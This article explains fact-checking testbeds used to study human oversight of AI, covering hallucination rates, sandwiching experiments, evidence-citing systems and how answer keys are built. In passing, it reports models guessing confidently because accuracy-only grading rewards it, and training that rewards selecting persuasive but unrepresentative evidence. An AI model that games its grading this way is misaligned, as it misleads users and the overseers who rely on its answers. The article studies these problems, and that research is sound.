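# Fact-checking AI answers as a test of human oversight

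## What a fact-checking testbed is

A fact-checking testbed is an experiment that measures how well people can supervise an AI system, at least on a task where right and wrong are mostly settled. The AI system writes a statement, and a person decides whether it is accurate, often with help such as passages from the web. Researchers then compare the person's decision with a label they already treat as correct, and repeat this across many statements and many people.

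The AI systems being checked are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A chatbot answers a question by making that prediction over and over. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, only examples of fluent language. A model learns spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow one. If the training text mentions the birthday once or never, the model can still produce a date in good English, but the date will probably be wrong.

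In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derived a lower limit on such errors. In a simplified setting, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong after this first stage of training is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, at least roughly 20% of the model's birthday answers should be false. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

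Later training removes many of these errors but not all, partly because developers mostly grade models on the share of questions they get right. Under that scoring, "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better. Newer models still have the problem in some form. *GauntletScore* (2026) notes that leading models add unsupported claims even when they have the source document to work from.

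Someone has to check a model's answers, and this can happen at three stages. During training, people rate answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind that raters prefer. A rater who approves a confident falsehood helps teach the model to produce more of them. During evaluation, people judge a sample of answers so that the developer knows how often the model is wrong. Once the model is in use, checking is left to whoever reads the answer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, found about 30 posts (19.6%) in which people shared an answer they had got from an AI and asked whether it was correct.

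Human checking is slow and costs money. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that it will be far too expensive to cover everything a very powerful model does, and describes handing much of the work to cheaper but less accurate AI judges. People also make mistakes. Some come from haste or inattention, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people can grade hard examples badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. A testbed can measure how badly people grade and what would help.

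### One trial, step by step

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The answers date from late 2023 and early 2024.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which fruits are worth eating in winter, and one sentence in its answer of a few paragraphs says that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. (The strawberry example comes from the paper, but the question is invented.) Software splits the answer into sentences, and this one becomes the target sentence, which the checker has to judge. The checker also sees the rest of the answer, because sentences often make no sense alone. For instance, nobody can check "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", another example from the paper, without knowing that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

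A claim is a statement that can be true or false. One sentence can hold several claims, and the strawberry sentence holds two:

- Strawberries contain vitamin C. One reputable source settles it.
- The amount is a significant share of what a person needs in a day. This takes two numbers, the vitamin C in a portion and the daily requirement, plus a judgement about what "significant" means.

In the assisted versions of the experiment, a box above the sentence shows material gathered by a second AI model, separate from the chatbot that wrote the answer. The researchers trained this model to break a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations and reach its own verdict. They can show the checker all of this material or only some of it. The quotations and search results are called the retrieved evidence.

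It found three quotations for the strawberries. A research review puts fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g. A health page gives 40 mg as the daily need for adults aged 19 to 64. The US Department of Agriculture's food database lists 58.8 mg per 100 g.

By the database figure of 58.8 mg, 100 g of strawberries covers about one and a half days' need for vitamin C. At the bottom of the review's range, it covers an eighth of one day's need. In its written summary of the second claim, the AI used the 58.8 mg figure and left out the range. Its overall verdict was "Accurate", with 95% confidence. The verdict is probably right, since HSE's *Vitamin C*, a page from the Irish health service, gives the same 40 mg daily need and lists strawberries among the good sources. But a checker who reads only the summary, and not the quotations, won't learn that the numbers vary a lot.

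The checker then rates the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or says that it contains nothing to check. The checker can also skip the sentence, though the instructions discourage it. A sentence is accurate only if every claim in it is, so a checker who accepts the first strawberry claim but rejects the second should not choose "Accurate".

Last, the researchers score the verdict. They reduce the options to two, "Accurate" and everything else, and look up the sentence in the answer key, the set of labels they treat as correct. Here the key records the majority view of three raters with special training in fact verification. If the key has "Accurate" and the checker chose "Disputed", the checker gets no credit, however good the reasons were, and "can't confidently assess" counts as a mistake too. (The key can itself be wrong, of course.)

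In the first round, 475 people did this without AI help. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. On average, their individual verdicts matched the key 75.1% of the time.

### The four parts

Every fact-checking testbed has four parts that researchers can vary: the claims, the checkers, the assistance and the answer key. In an earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The experiment had the same four parts, even though participants chose answers instead of judging finished sentences.

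| Part | Jain and colleagues | Bowman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,918 sentences from real chatbot answers | 100 exam questions, and 100 questions about short stories too long to read in the time allowed |
| Checkers | Paid participants with no special skill in fact-checking | Ten people from a data-labelling firm, five per task |
| Assistance | From none at all up to a full AI report | Free conversation with a chatbot |
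| Answer key | Majority of three trained raters | Labels that came with the question sets |

Assistance means anything an AI gives the checker to help with the verdict. Jain and colleagues treated it as a set of layers: search results, selected quotations, the AI's reasoning about each claim, its verdicts and its confidence score. They ran ten versions of the experiment, each with different people. One version had no assistance, eight showed different combinations of the layers, and one showed two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts.

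These choices can change the result. Si and colleagues (2024) also varied the help people received in a fact-checking study. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), explanations from a language model made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. A figure for how well people check AI answers is hard to interpret without knowing who the people were, which answers they checked, what help they had and whose answer key was used.

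### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Researchers build these fact-checking experiments to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at the task than their supervisors.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may be better than us at most of the relevant skills. The first problem is a shortage of human hours, but more hours won't necessarily fix the second, which is a shortage of human ability. Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean covering a larger number of outputs. The work is still largely experimental, and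 *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

Human oversight is hard to study when an AI is better than every human at a task, because it is unclear who could judge whether the human overseers were right.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way round it in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness and might have been able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to continue a prompt the way a random internet user might. The challenge was for people who knew less than the model to get its best advice and to know whether they had succeeded.

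Cotra proposed practising on tasks where some humans still know more than the model. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so the model is sandwiched between them. The less capable group then tries to match the more capable group's judgements, using the methods the researchers are testing. For example, people who can't code might try to train a model to write short programs as well as one trained by software engineers. People who speak only English might do the same with French translation.

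Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. They cannot use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts wait until the end to judge how well the non-experts did. The researchers then revise the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because one day there may be no experts to catch the mistakes.

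Their own experiment was a relaxed version in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing labels replaced the experts. With the chatbot's help, people beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. That is encouraging, but the results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did very well alone (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others), because sandwiching requires participants who don't outscore the model without help. The exclusion is defensible, but it means that whether a given model and set of questions are suitable for sandwiching depends on who takes part.

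Fact-checking fits the same pattern. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind describes raters who are weaker fact-checkers than the AI assistant, which is weaker than expert fact-checkers. In the later paper, the AI did outperform the raters. Its own verdicts matched the answer key 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unassisted individuals. The experts have no score because they wrote the key.

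It is a loose sandwich, though, because the checkers could search the web and read expert writing, such as a government nutrition database, which the strict version rules out. The assistant had also learned from demonstrations by people trained in fact verification. Success is therefore good evidence that people can find and use what experts have already written down, but much weaker evidence about questions that no expert has answered.

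### Testing the checker and testing the model

Journalists also fact-check what politicians and other public figures say and publish their verdicts for readers, but nobody normally grades those verdicts against a hidden answer key. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, is a crowd version of this. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) studied notes there that were written by language models and judged by the platform's self-selected raters. A note does well if those raters approve of it. A testbed examines the approval itself, because a checker can approve a false sentence.

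Benchmarks are easy to confuse with testbeds because both have an answer key and produce a percentage. The benchmarks SimpleQA and LLM-AggreFact don't test a person's judgement, though. SimpleQA scores a model on its answers to 4,326 questions. LLM-AggreFact, the public leaderboard in *GauntletScore*, is closer to a testbed because it scores automatic checkers, which are programs that decide whether a document supports a claim.

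The two kinds of score can also distort each other. In an invented example, a model writes 100 sentences, 90 of them accurate, so a benchmark would score it 90%. A checker who marks every sentence "Accurate" without reading it also scores 90%, but has a false-accept rate (the share of wrong claims passed as correct) of 100%. A second checker catches 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly rejects 12 accurate sentences, which gives 86% accuracy and a false-accept rate of 20%. The second checker is the better choice for anyone who wants errors caught, but ranking the checkers by accuracy would put the first one ahead.

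## Why researchers chose factual claims

Researchers could study human oversight with almost any task that an AI does better than some people. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers gave three reasons for choosing factual claims: false statements are a realistic safety problem, people already struggle to catch them, and the truth of a statement is "arguably more objective" than a judgement of preference or quality. In the later paper, Jain and colleagues kept the first two reasons but dropped the one about objectivity.

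Sandwiching also needs groups with different levels of skill, and older work at OpenAI and DeepMind adds the idea that evidence can make up for missing knowledge. Put together, the case for the task has five premises:

1. Models in use make false claims often enough to matter.
2. Ordinary people find these claims hard to check, so there is room to improve.
3. People dispute facts less than they dispute preference or quality, so researchers can score a checker.
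4. A checker can look at evidence for a claim without being an expert in the subject.
5. The AI, the checkers and the experts differ in skill.

If all of this holds, an experiment can show whether people with some help can supervise a model that outperforms them. Some of the premises matter more than others. The experiment couldn't be scored unless people could agree on what was true. It could still be run if models stopped making false claims, because their old answers would work as test material.

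### Models still make false claims

A current model's error rate depends heavily on what people ask it and on how readily it responds "I don't know".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to produce errors, and warns that the results do not show how often the models make errors in ordinary use.

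Newer models don't always make fewer errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares it with Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. The newer model declined less often, so it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. Mythos Preview, another 2026 Anthropic model, was very cautious. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that model's system card, it answered "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions in a multilingual test and got 12.1% wrong, the lowest share of the models compared. If the other 32.7% were right, it was still wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it tried to answer.

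The clearest figures for ordinary use are older ones from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers models from 2025. In answers by gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong, and 4.8% of answers contained at least one major wrong claim. The figures for o3, an older model, were 12.7% and 22.0%. The average gpt-5-thinking answer contained 7.2 correct claims, so there was roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. Most of those errors were presumably minor, since only about one answer in twenty had a major one.

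Error rates like these vary a lot even for a single model. Aigazine, reporting on a later OpenAI system card, says that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. The claim error rate is much lower than in the production figures, but the rate of bad answers is higher, so the two tests must have used different prompts or different grading. The same report gives rates of 0.8% and 5.8% for the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking. For GPT-5.5 Instant, released in 2026, Claimer's *Public evidence library* cites OpenAI's figure of 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. Without GPT-5.3 Instant's error rate, it is impossible to tell from this figure how often the newer model is wrong.

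Models do much worse on benchmarks, which use harder questions. In the FACTS test results that Google DeepMind (2025) published in December, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 68.8% overall.

False claims are still a problem, but they are getting rarer in everyday answers, so researchers have to check more claims to build a testbed. To find 100 wrong claims, they need to check about 2,200 at an error rate of 4.5% and 12,500 at 0.8%.

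### People find the claims hard to check

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, unassisted individuals matched the answer key on 75.1% of the sentences. The majority verdict of several people matched it slightly more often, at 80.6%. In a later round, people from the same pool, by then more used to the task, reached 82.7% individually. That closed about 30% of the gap between the original individual score and a perfect one, so some of the difficulty came from inexperience.

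Better-educated raters have trouble too. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web. The researchers believed that it invented fewer facts than plain GPT-3, but they didn't test this directly because their raters, most of whom had a university degree, found it hard to spot subtle inventions.

AI models have less and less room to improve on short questions with a single answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 such questions, on which the best model scored 55.6 out of 100. By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was answering 72.1% correctly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) then gave 300 of the questions to GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and it got 98.3% right on the portion they used for testing. GPT-5-mini is a small model and probably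 didn't remember that much more than Gemini 3 Pro. It's more likely that it could search the web.

Xu and colleagues left these questions out of their experiments on combining people with AI because only three of the 180 test questions still had a wrong AI answer for people to correct. People working alone averaged 79.8%, so good help could still have raised their scores by almost 20 points, and Bridgers's point about room to improve still holds for them. But a testbed that aims to show people and AI doing better together also needs an AI that makes a fair number of mistakes, and AI may no longer make enough on short factual questions. For now, it still does on harder questions that take more searching, where GPT-5-mini got 86.7% and people got 58.5%.

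### Facts are easier to score than preferences

Bridgers wants a measure that researchers can steadily improve against. If one group of checkers sees search results and another sees the AI's reasoning, the researchers can compare how often each group matches the answer key. They couldn't do this if the checkers were judging which of two answers is nicer to read, because that question has no answer key.

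Preferences are also noisy. The WebGPT raters, who had completed a paid trial and received detailed instructions, compared pairs of answers and chose the more useful one. They agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74%, counting a tie as half an agreement. Nakano and colleagues give no matching figure for purely factual verdicts, so it isn't clear how much higher agreement on facts would have been. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between their model's answers and human ones, and found that people often chose based on layout rather than content.

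Scoring factual claims still requires rules, though. For one of their comparisons, Nakano and colleagues told raters to accept an answer if it had been accurate at any point in the last ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were therefore all correct answers to a question about the current US president. The rule makes sense for old questions from Reddit, but a testbed with a stricter rule would mark two of those answers wrong. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and Haas and colleagues made their set partly to remove incorrect labels in the original SimpleQA. "Arguably more objective" seems about right, since a date or a vitamin content is much easier to score than helpfulness but still requires someone to decide which answers to accept.

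### Evidence can help a weaker judge

Someone who knows nothing about goats can still read a passage about their domestication and judge whether it supports a sentence in an AI's answer. If this works in general, a person can check a model that knows far more than they do. OpenAI and DeepMind both built systems based on this idea before the current testbeds existed.

WebGPT used a text-only web browser. It typed commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage, and the software saved each quotation with the title of its page. The model then wrote an answer from the question and the saved quotations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

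OpenAI's raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the evidence supported each claim, and then chose the better answer overall. A claim counted as "supported" if a reliable source backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Raters didn't have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be too difficult and subjective. Comparing a claim with a passage is easier than finding out whether the claim is true, and it is easier to write clear instructions for. Even so, one comparison took around ten minutes.

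The careful marking of claims had limited influence, because most of the steps were optional 90% of the time and training used only the final choice between the two answers. The result was still good for 2021, and raters preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

DeepMind's system, GopherCite, followed about three months later. It gave a single quotation with each answer, and the software forced the quotation to match the source word for word, so the model couldn't make one up. Menick and colleagues asked raters two separate questions about each answer:

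- **Is it plausible?** A plausible answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply, the kind that would make sense in a conversation.
- **Is it supported?** The quotation has to be enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. A rater who needs more information, or who happens to know that the answer is false, should say no.

An answer can pass either test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page with those words. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, GopherCite gave a date in March 1977, which was plausible but not supported, because the verse it quoted had no date in it.

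The best versions passed both tests on 80% of the short factual questions and 67% of the questions from the Reddit forum. Menick and colleagues then tried TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. Separately, raters judged the same answers without the quotations, using the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22.2% both true and informative. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotations, had scored 21.2%.

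In one failure, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. In another, it was asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. It answered "burn them", with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine, but one is about an advertisement and the other about a fictional world. The raters' comments suggest they knew the answers were false, so under the instructions they should have rejected them. Part of the gap therefore comes from raters applying the rule loosely.

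Better instructions would not fix all of the model's errors. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model had nothing to quote in support of the true answer. When asked how much of the brain people use, it could quote an article debunking the 10% myth, and it answered correctly.

A rater who insists on a supporting quotation will accept some false claims and reject some true ones. Serious sources can also mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of a quoted study that looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know that several later studies failed to replicate it. Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. To back up "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a model would have to list the occupation of every president.

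Training can make the problem worse. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that their method rewards a model for picking passages that raters find convincing, even if they aren't a fair sample of the evidence. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so people may rely on it too much. WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative, although the scoring was not identical. Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's performance to the search engine's filtering and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources, whereas GopherCite used whatever pages the search returned. WebGPT still made mistakes, such as telling one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

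Evidence helps a weaker judge mostly when it is selected fairly or when the judge can look for more. The testbed that Jain and colleagues built partly meets these conditions (Vladimir Mikulik worked on both that project and GopherCite). A separate model gathers the evidence, and checkers can run their own searches. They must also judge whether the sentence is accurate, not just whether a quotation supports it. A checker who accepted the "wings" claim because of the slogan would be marked wrong.

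### The AI, the checkers and the experts differ in skill

Jain and colleagues found that the AI led unassisted individuals by 12.6 percentage points in the first round, but led the more practised people in the later round by only 5 points.

The researchers could not measure how much better the trained expert raters were than the AI, because the raters' verdicts served as the answer key. The AI disagreed with the key on about 236 sentences, and all of these count as the AI's mistakes, though some are probably the raters' mistakes.

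As models improve, an AI could become better at fact-checking than the trained raters, and it would then be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with them. Jain and colleagues expect that reliable expert labels will become harder to collect and that researchers may need new ways of making answer keys. It seems safe to assume that most untrained people are weaker checkers than the AI, but less safe to assume that experts are stronger, and newer models will cast doubt on the second assumption first.

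### Rival tasks

Fact-checking scores don't show why a checker misjudged a sentence, which makes oversight harder to study. The checker might have run out of time, failed to find the right page or not understood the subject. Three other kinds of task make these causes easier to tell apart.

| Task | What the judge is missing | Where the answer key comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Some mix of time, information and understanding | Trained people who research each sentence |
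| Reading questions with the text hidden | The text | People who have read the text |
| Expert exam questions | Understanding of the subject | Experts who write the questions |
| Code with planted bugs | The location of the error | Whoever planted the bug |

In hidden-text experiments, the AI can read a long story that the person judging its answers cannot. The researchers control what the judge sees, so if the judge does better than guessing, the improvement must come from something the AI passed on. Fact-checkers, by contrast, may already know the answer or find it through their own search. The hidden text seems to matter for the results, since in Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, debate helped only when one side knew something the judge didn't. The set-up is rather artificial, however, because someone overseeing a real AI system can often open the document but lacks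 the time to read it or the background to understand it.

Exam questions test what happens when having the information isn't enough. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote so that a web search would not settle them. The judge can see the whole question and still not know which answer is right. In Xu and colleagues' study, people averaged 38.3% on the hardest part of GPQA, and GPT-5-mini got 68.2%. This is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, where the overseer cannot follow the subject at all. But picking the one correct option from a fixed list is not much like checking the loose, half-qualified sentences that chatbots write.

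In a planted-bug test, someone inserts an error into a working program and a reviewer tries to find it. Because the researchers know where the bug is, they can tell whether the reviewer found it or complained about something harmless. They can't tell this from sentence-level fact-checking, where a checker who rejects a sentence containing one true claim and one false one gets full credit even if they objected to the true claim.

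OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code, on bugs that people had deliberately inserted. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The weakness of this method is that a model's own mistakes may be harder to notice than errors chosen by a person, or different in kind. Jain and colleagues instead took the false sentences in their experiment from answers that Gemini had produced.

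## What counts as accurate and who decides

An answer key is a record of what some people decided about a set of sentences. Before asking how good their decisions were, it helps to separate four things that a sentence can get right or wrong:

- Accuracy: what the sentence states is true.
- Support: a particular source gives enough reason to believe the whole sentence.
- Consensus: experts who know the current evidence mostly accept the sentence.
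- Completeness: the sentence leaves out nothing that would change what a reader takes from it.

Researchers can't look up the truth directly, so they define accuracy through evidence, and their definitions differ. For Jain and colleagues, a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well specialists check AI-written research reports, counts a sentence as accurate only if at least one source supports every claim in it and no equally credible source contradicts any of them. A true claim that nobody has written about could pass the first definition but would fail the second. A claim backed by ten large trials and contradicted by one small but reputable study could fail the first and pass the second.

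### Four hard cases

A chatbot might correctly write that strawberries contain vitamin C but link to a page about growing them, which doesn't support the claim. This kind of mismatch seems to be common. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025). They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%, so at least 11% had serious sourcing problems but no major accuracy problems.

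Sometimes the citation is part of the claim. One sentence in the DeepFact material credited two findings about antibiotic resistance to two different papers. The researchers swapped the papers' names to create a test item. The findings themselves were unchanged, but the sentence was now false because it credited each one to the wrong paper.

A sentence can also be faithful to a source that is out of date. SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, includes the claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Its answer key marks this as true because a study abstract supports it. Huang and colleagues point to later studies with longer follow-up, including one from 2024, that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A checker who reads only the abstract should accept the claim, while one who reads the later work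 might reject it. The later work doesn't settle the question, though, because it covers a wider range of illness, including high blood pressure, and the claim is only about serious events.

When researchers disagree about a claim, a sentence that states one side as fact has no settled verdict, although a sentence that reports the disagreement can be accurate. The DeepFact scheme labels a claim "inconclusive" when the evidence conflicts and nothing clearly resolves it.

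The last case is the true sentence that misleads by omission. A report in the DeepFact material stated that, among 245 people learning a language with Duolingo, perseverance was one of the factors associated with better listening scores, although motivation and age also played roles. Without the clause about motivation and age, the sentence would still be true, but a reader would probably give perseverance too much credit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit on those methods, because the evidence can fully support a sentence while readers infer something that the evidence doesn't support. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines the same problem in news previews that are correct but mislead because they omit something in the full article.

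Journalists' rating scales make some allowance for omissions. In PolitiFact's scale, as given in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), "mostly true" covers accurate statements that need more information, and "half true" covers partly accurate ones that leave out important details. But *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) points out that fact-checkers have no agreed set of categories. If a key has only "accurate" and "inaccurate", neither label fits the Duolingo sentence well.

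### Claim, sentence or whole answer

If an answer makes eight claims in four sentences and one claim is wrong, the error rate is 12.5% when researchers count claims, 25% when they count sentences and 100% when they count answers.

The smallest unit is the atomic claim, a statement with a single piece of information. Checking atomic claims shows exactly where an error is, but splitting an answer into them can remove context. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film. Splitting can also lose the link between two claims. "She resigned because of the scandal" contains the claims that she resigned and that there was a scandal, and both can be true even if she resigned for another reason.

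Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose that missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. Including all the context creates a different problem, because the claim is no longer small. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither extreme is ideal, and *SoK* found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth.

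Software that splits answers into claims is also inconsistent. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the same extraction twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. One list included "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two separate facts about the same woman.

Checking whole sentences avoids the need to extract individual claims. Huang and colleagues chose sentences to keep extraction errors out of the answer key, and Jain and colleagues chose them because good labels were easier to collect for sentences than for whole answers. But one wrong claim fails the whole sentence, so long sentences fail more often. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a sentence with four claims passes 81% of the time.

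Only someone who reads the whole answer can tell whether it addresses the question. Amatya and colleagues asked a model for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model had no information about him, so it wrote that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. An automatic checker found support for nearly all of the answer. About two fifths of answers from the models that answered at length contained true but irrelevant claims like these, and leaving them out lowered the models' scores by 4 to 15 percentage points. But whole answers are much harder to label, because someone has to weigh one serious error against a dozen correct trivialities. Longer answers also contain more claims, and each is slightly less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.5% of the facts in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies had support, but only 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words.

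### Scoring "unsupported" as "inaccurate"

Most studies reduce their labels to two before scoring, usually by counting "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", as Jain and colleagues do. This simplifies the arithmetic but combines three different situations. A false sentence needs correcting, a disputed one needs the other side added, and an unsupported one may only need a longer search. It also gives a checker who finds a clear refutation the same credit as one who gives up after a minute and chooses "unsupported".

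The score also depends on which source the claims are checked against. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against web search results, an average of 35% of the claims from their untrained baseline model were supported. When they checked the same claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead, the figure fell to 14%. Zhao and colleagues give an example from FActScore, an automatic checker that consults a single Wikipedia page. It marked a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because it consulted the page for Lanny Flaherty, one of the actors, and the director's name is on the film's page.

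Other researchers classify claims differently. When Huang and colleagues tested their own checker on Factcheck-Bench, they counted partially supported claims as true and dropped unsupported ones, as an earlier study had done. A claim for which nobody found evidence therefore counts as an error in one benchmark and is left out of another, so their percentages aren't really comparable.

### Crowd workers and researchers as judges

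The people who write the answer key may be no better at the task than the AI they are grading. In 2024, Google DeepMind compared crowd workers with SAFE, an automatic checker that splits an answer into facts and looks up each one with Google Search. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's verdicts matched the crowd's on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When 100 of the disagreements were checked, SAFE was judged right in 76. The article does not identify who made these judgments, which were in effect a second answer key. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, objected that "superhuman" here might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

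That comparison also can't measure how often SAFE and the crowd made the same mistake, because it relies on a sample of their disagreements. SAFE's accuracy was about 93% if it was right in 76% of all the disagreements and both sides were right whenever they agreed. Zhao and colleagues later had three people with full internet access label 786 biography facts, and SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84.5%. Those were different facts, so the gap doesn't prove that shared mistakes were common in 2024, but it does make 93% look optimistic.

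Researchers who label claims by hand also disagree. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported an audit of VeriScore, another automatic checker. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, using only the same search results for each claim. They could answer "cannot tell", which counted as unsupported. They agreed on 78% of the 261 claims that both judged.

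Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.50, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 56% of the claims. The two annotators agreed on about 78%, half of the possible improvement over chance. They had identical evidence, so their disagreements must have come from how they read it, not from what they found. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, so agreement on an ordinary set of claims could be higher or lower.

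Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The search results did support about a third of the claims it rejected, so VeriScore probably makes models look less factual than they are.

Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are accurate. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first, which raises agreement without improving the labels.

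### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Experts should make better judges than crowd workers, and *DeepFact* (March 2026) tested this under fairly favourable conditions. Huang and colleagues, from Duke University and Amazon, recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialism. AI systems from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project searched the web and wrote a report on each question. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five students.

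The specialists judged around 40 sentences per report, which the researchers had selected for being important or likely to be wrong. About a quarter of the total were hidden test claims with known answers. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

They got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, well below the 84% that someone would have scored by rejecting every claim without reading it. The researchers had aimed for four unsupported claims to every supported one, and 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained errors that the researchers had planted.

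But this mix also makes the figure a poor guide to how well specialists check ordinary reports. If they correctly accepted all 23 true claims, they must have caught 64 of the 120 planted errors to reach 60.8% and missed the other 56, a false-accept rate of 47%. Outside the planted claims, 27% of the sentences in the test set were unsupported. At that false-accept rate, the same people would score about 87% on a set with that share of errors. If they rejected some of the true claims, they must have caught more of the planted errors, but even if they rejected all 23, they missed more than a quarter of the errors.

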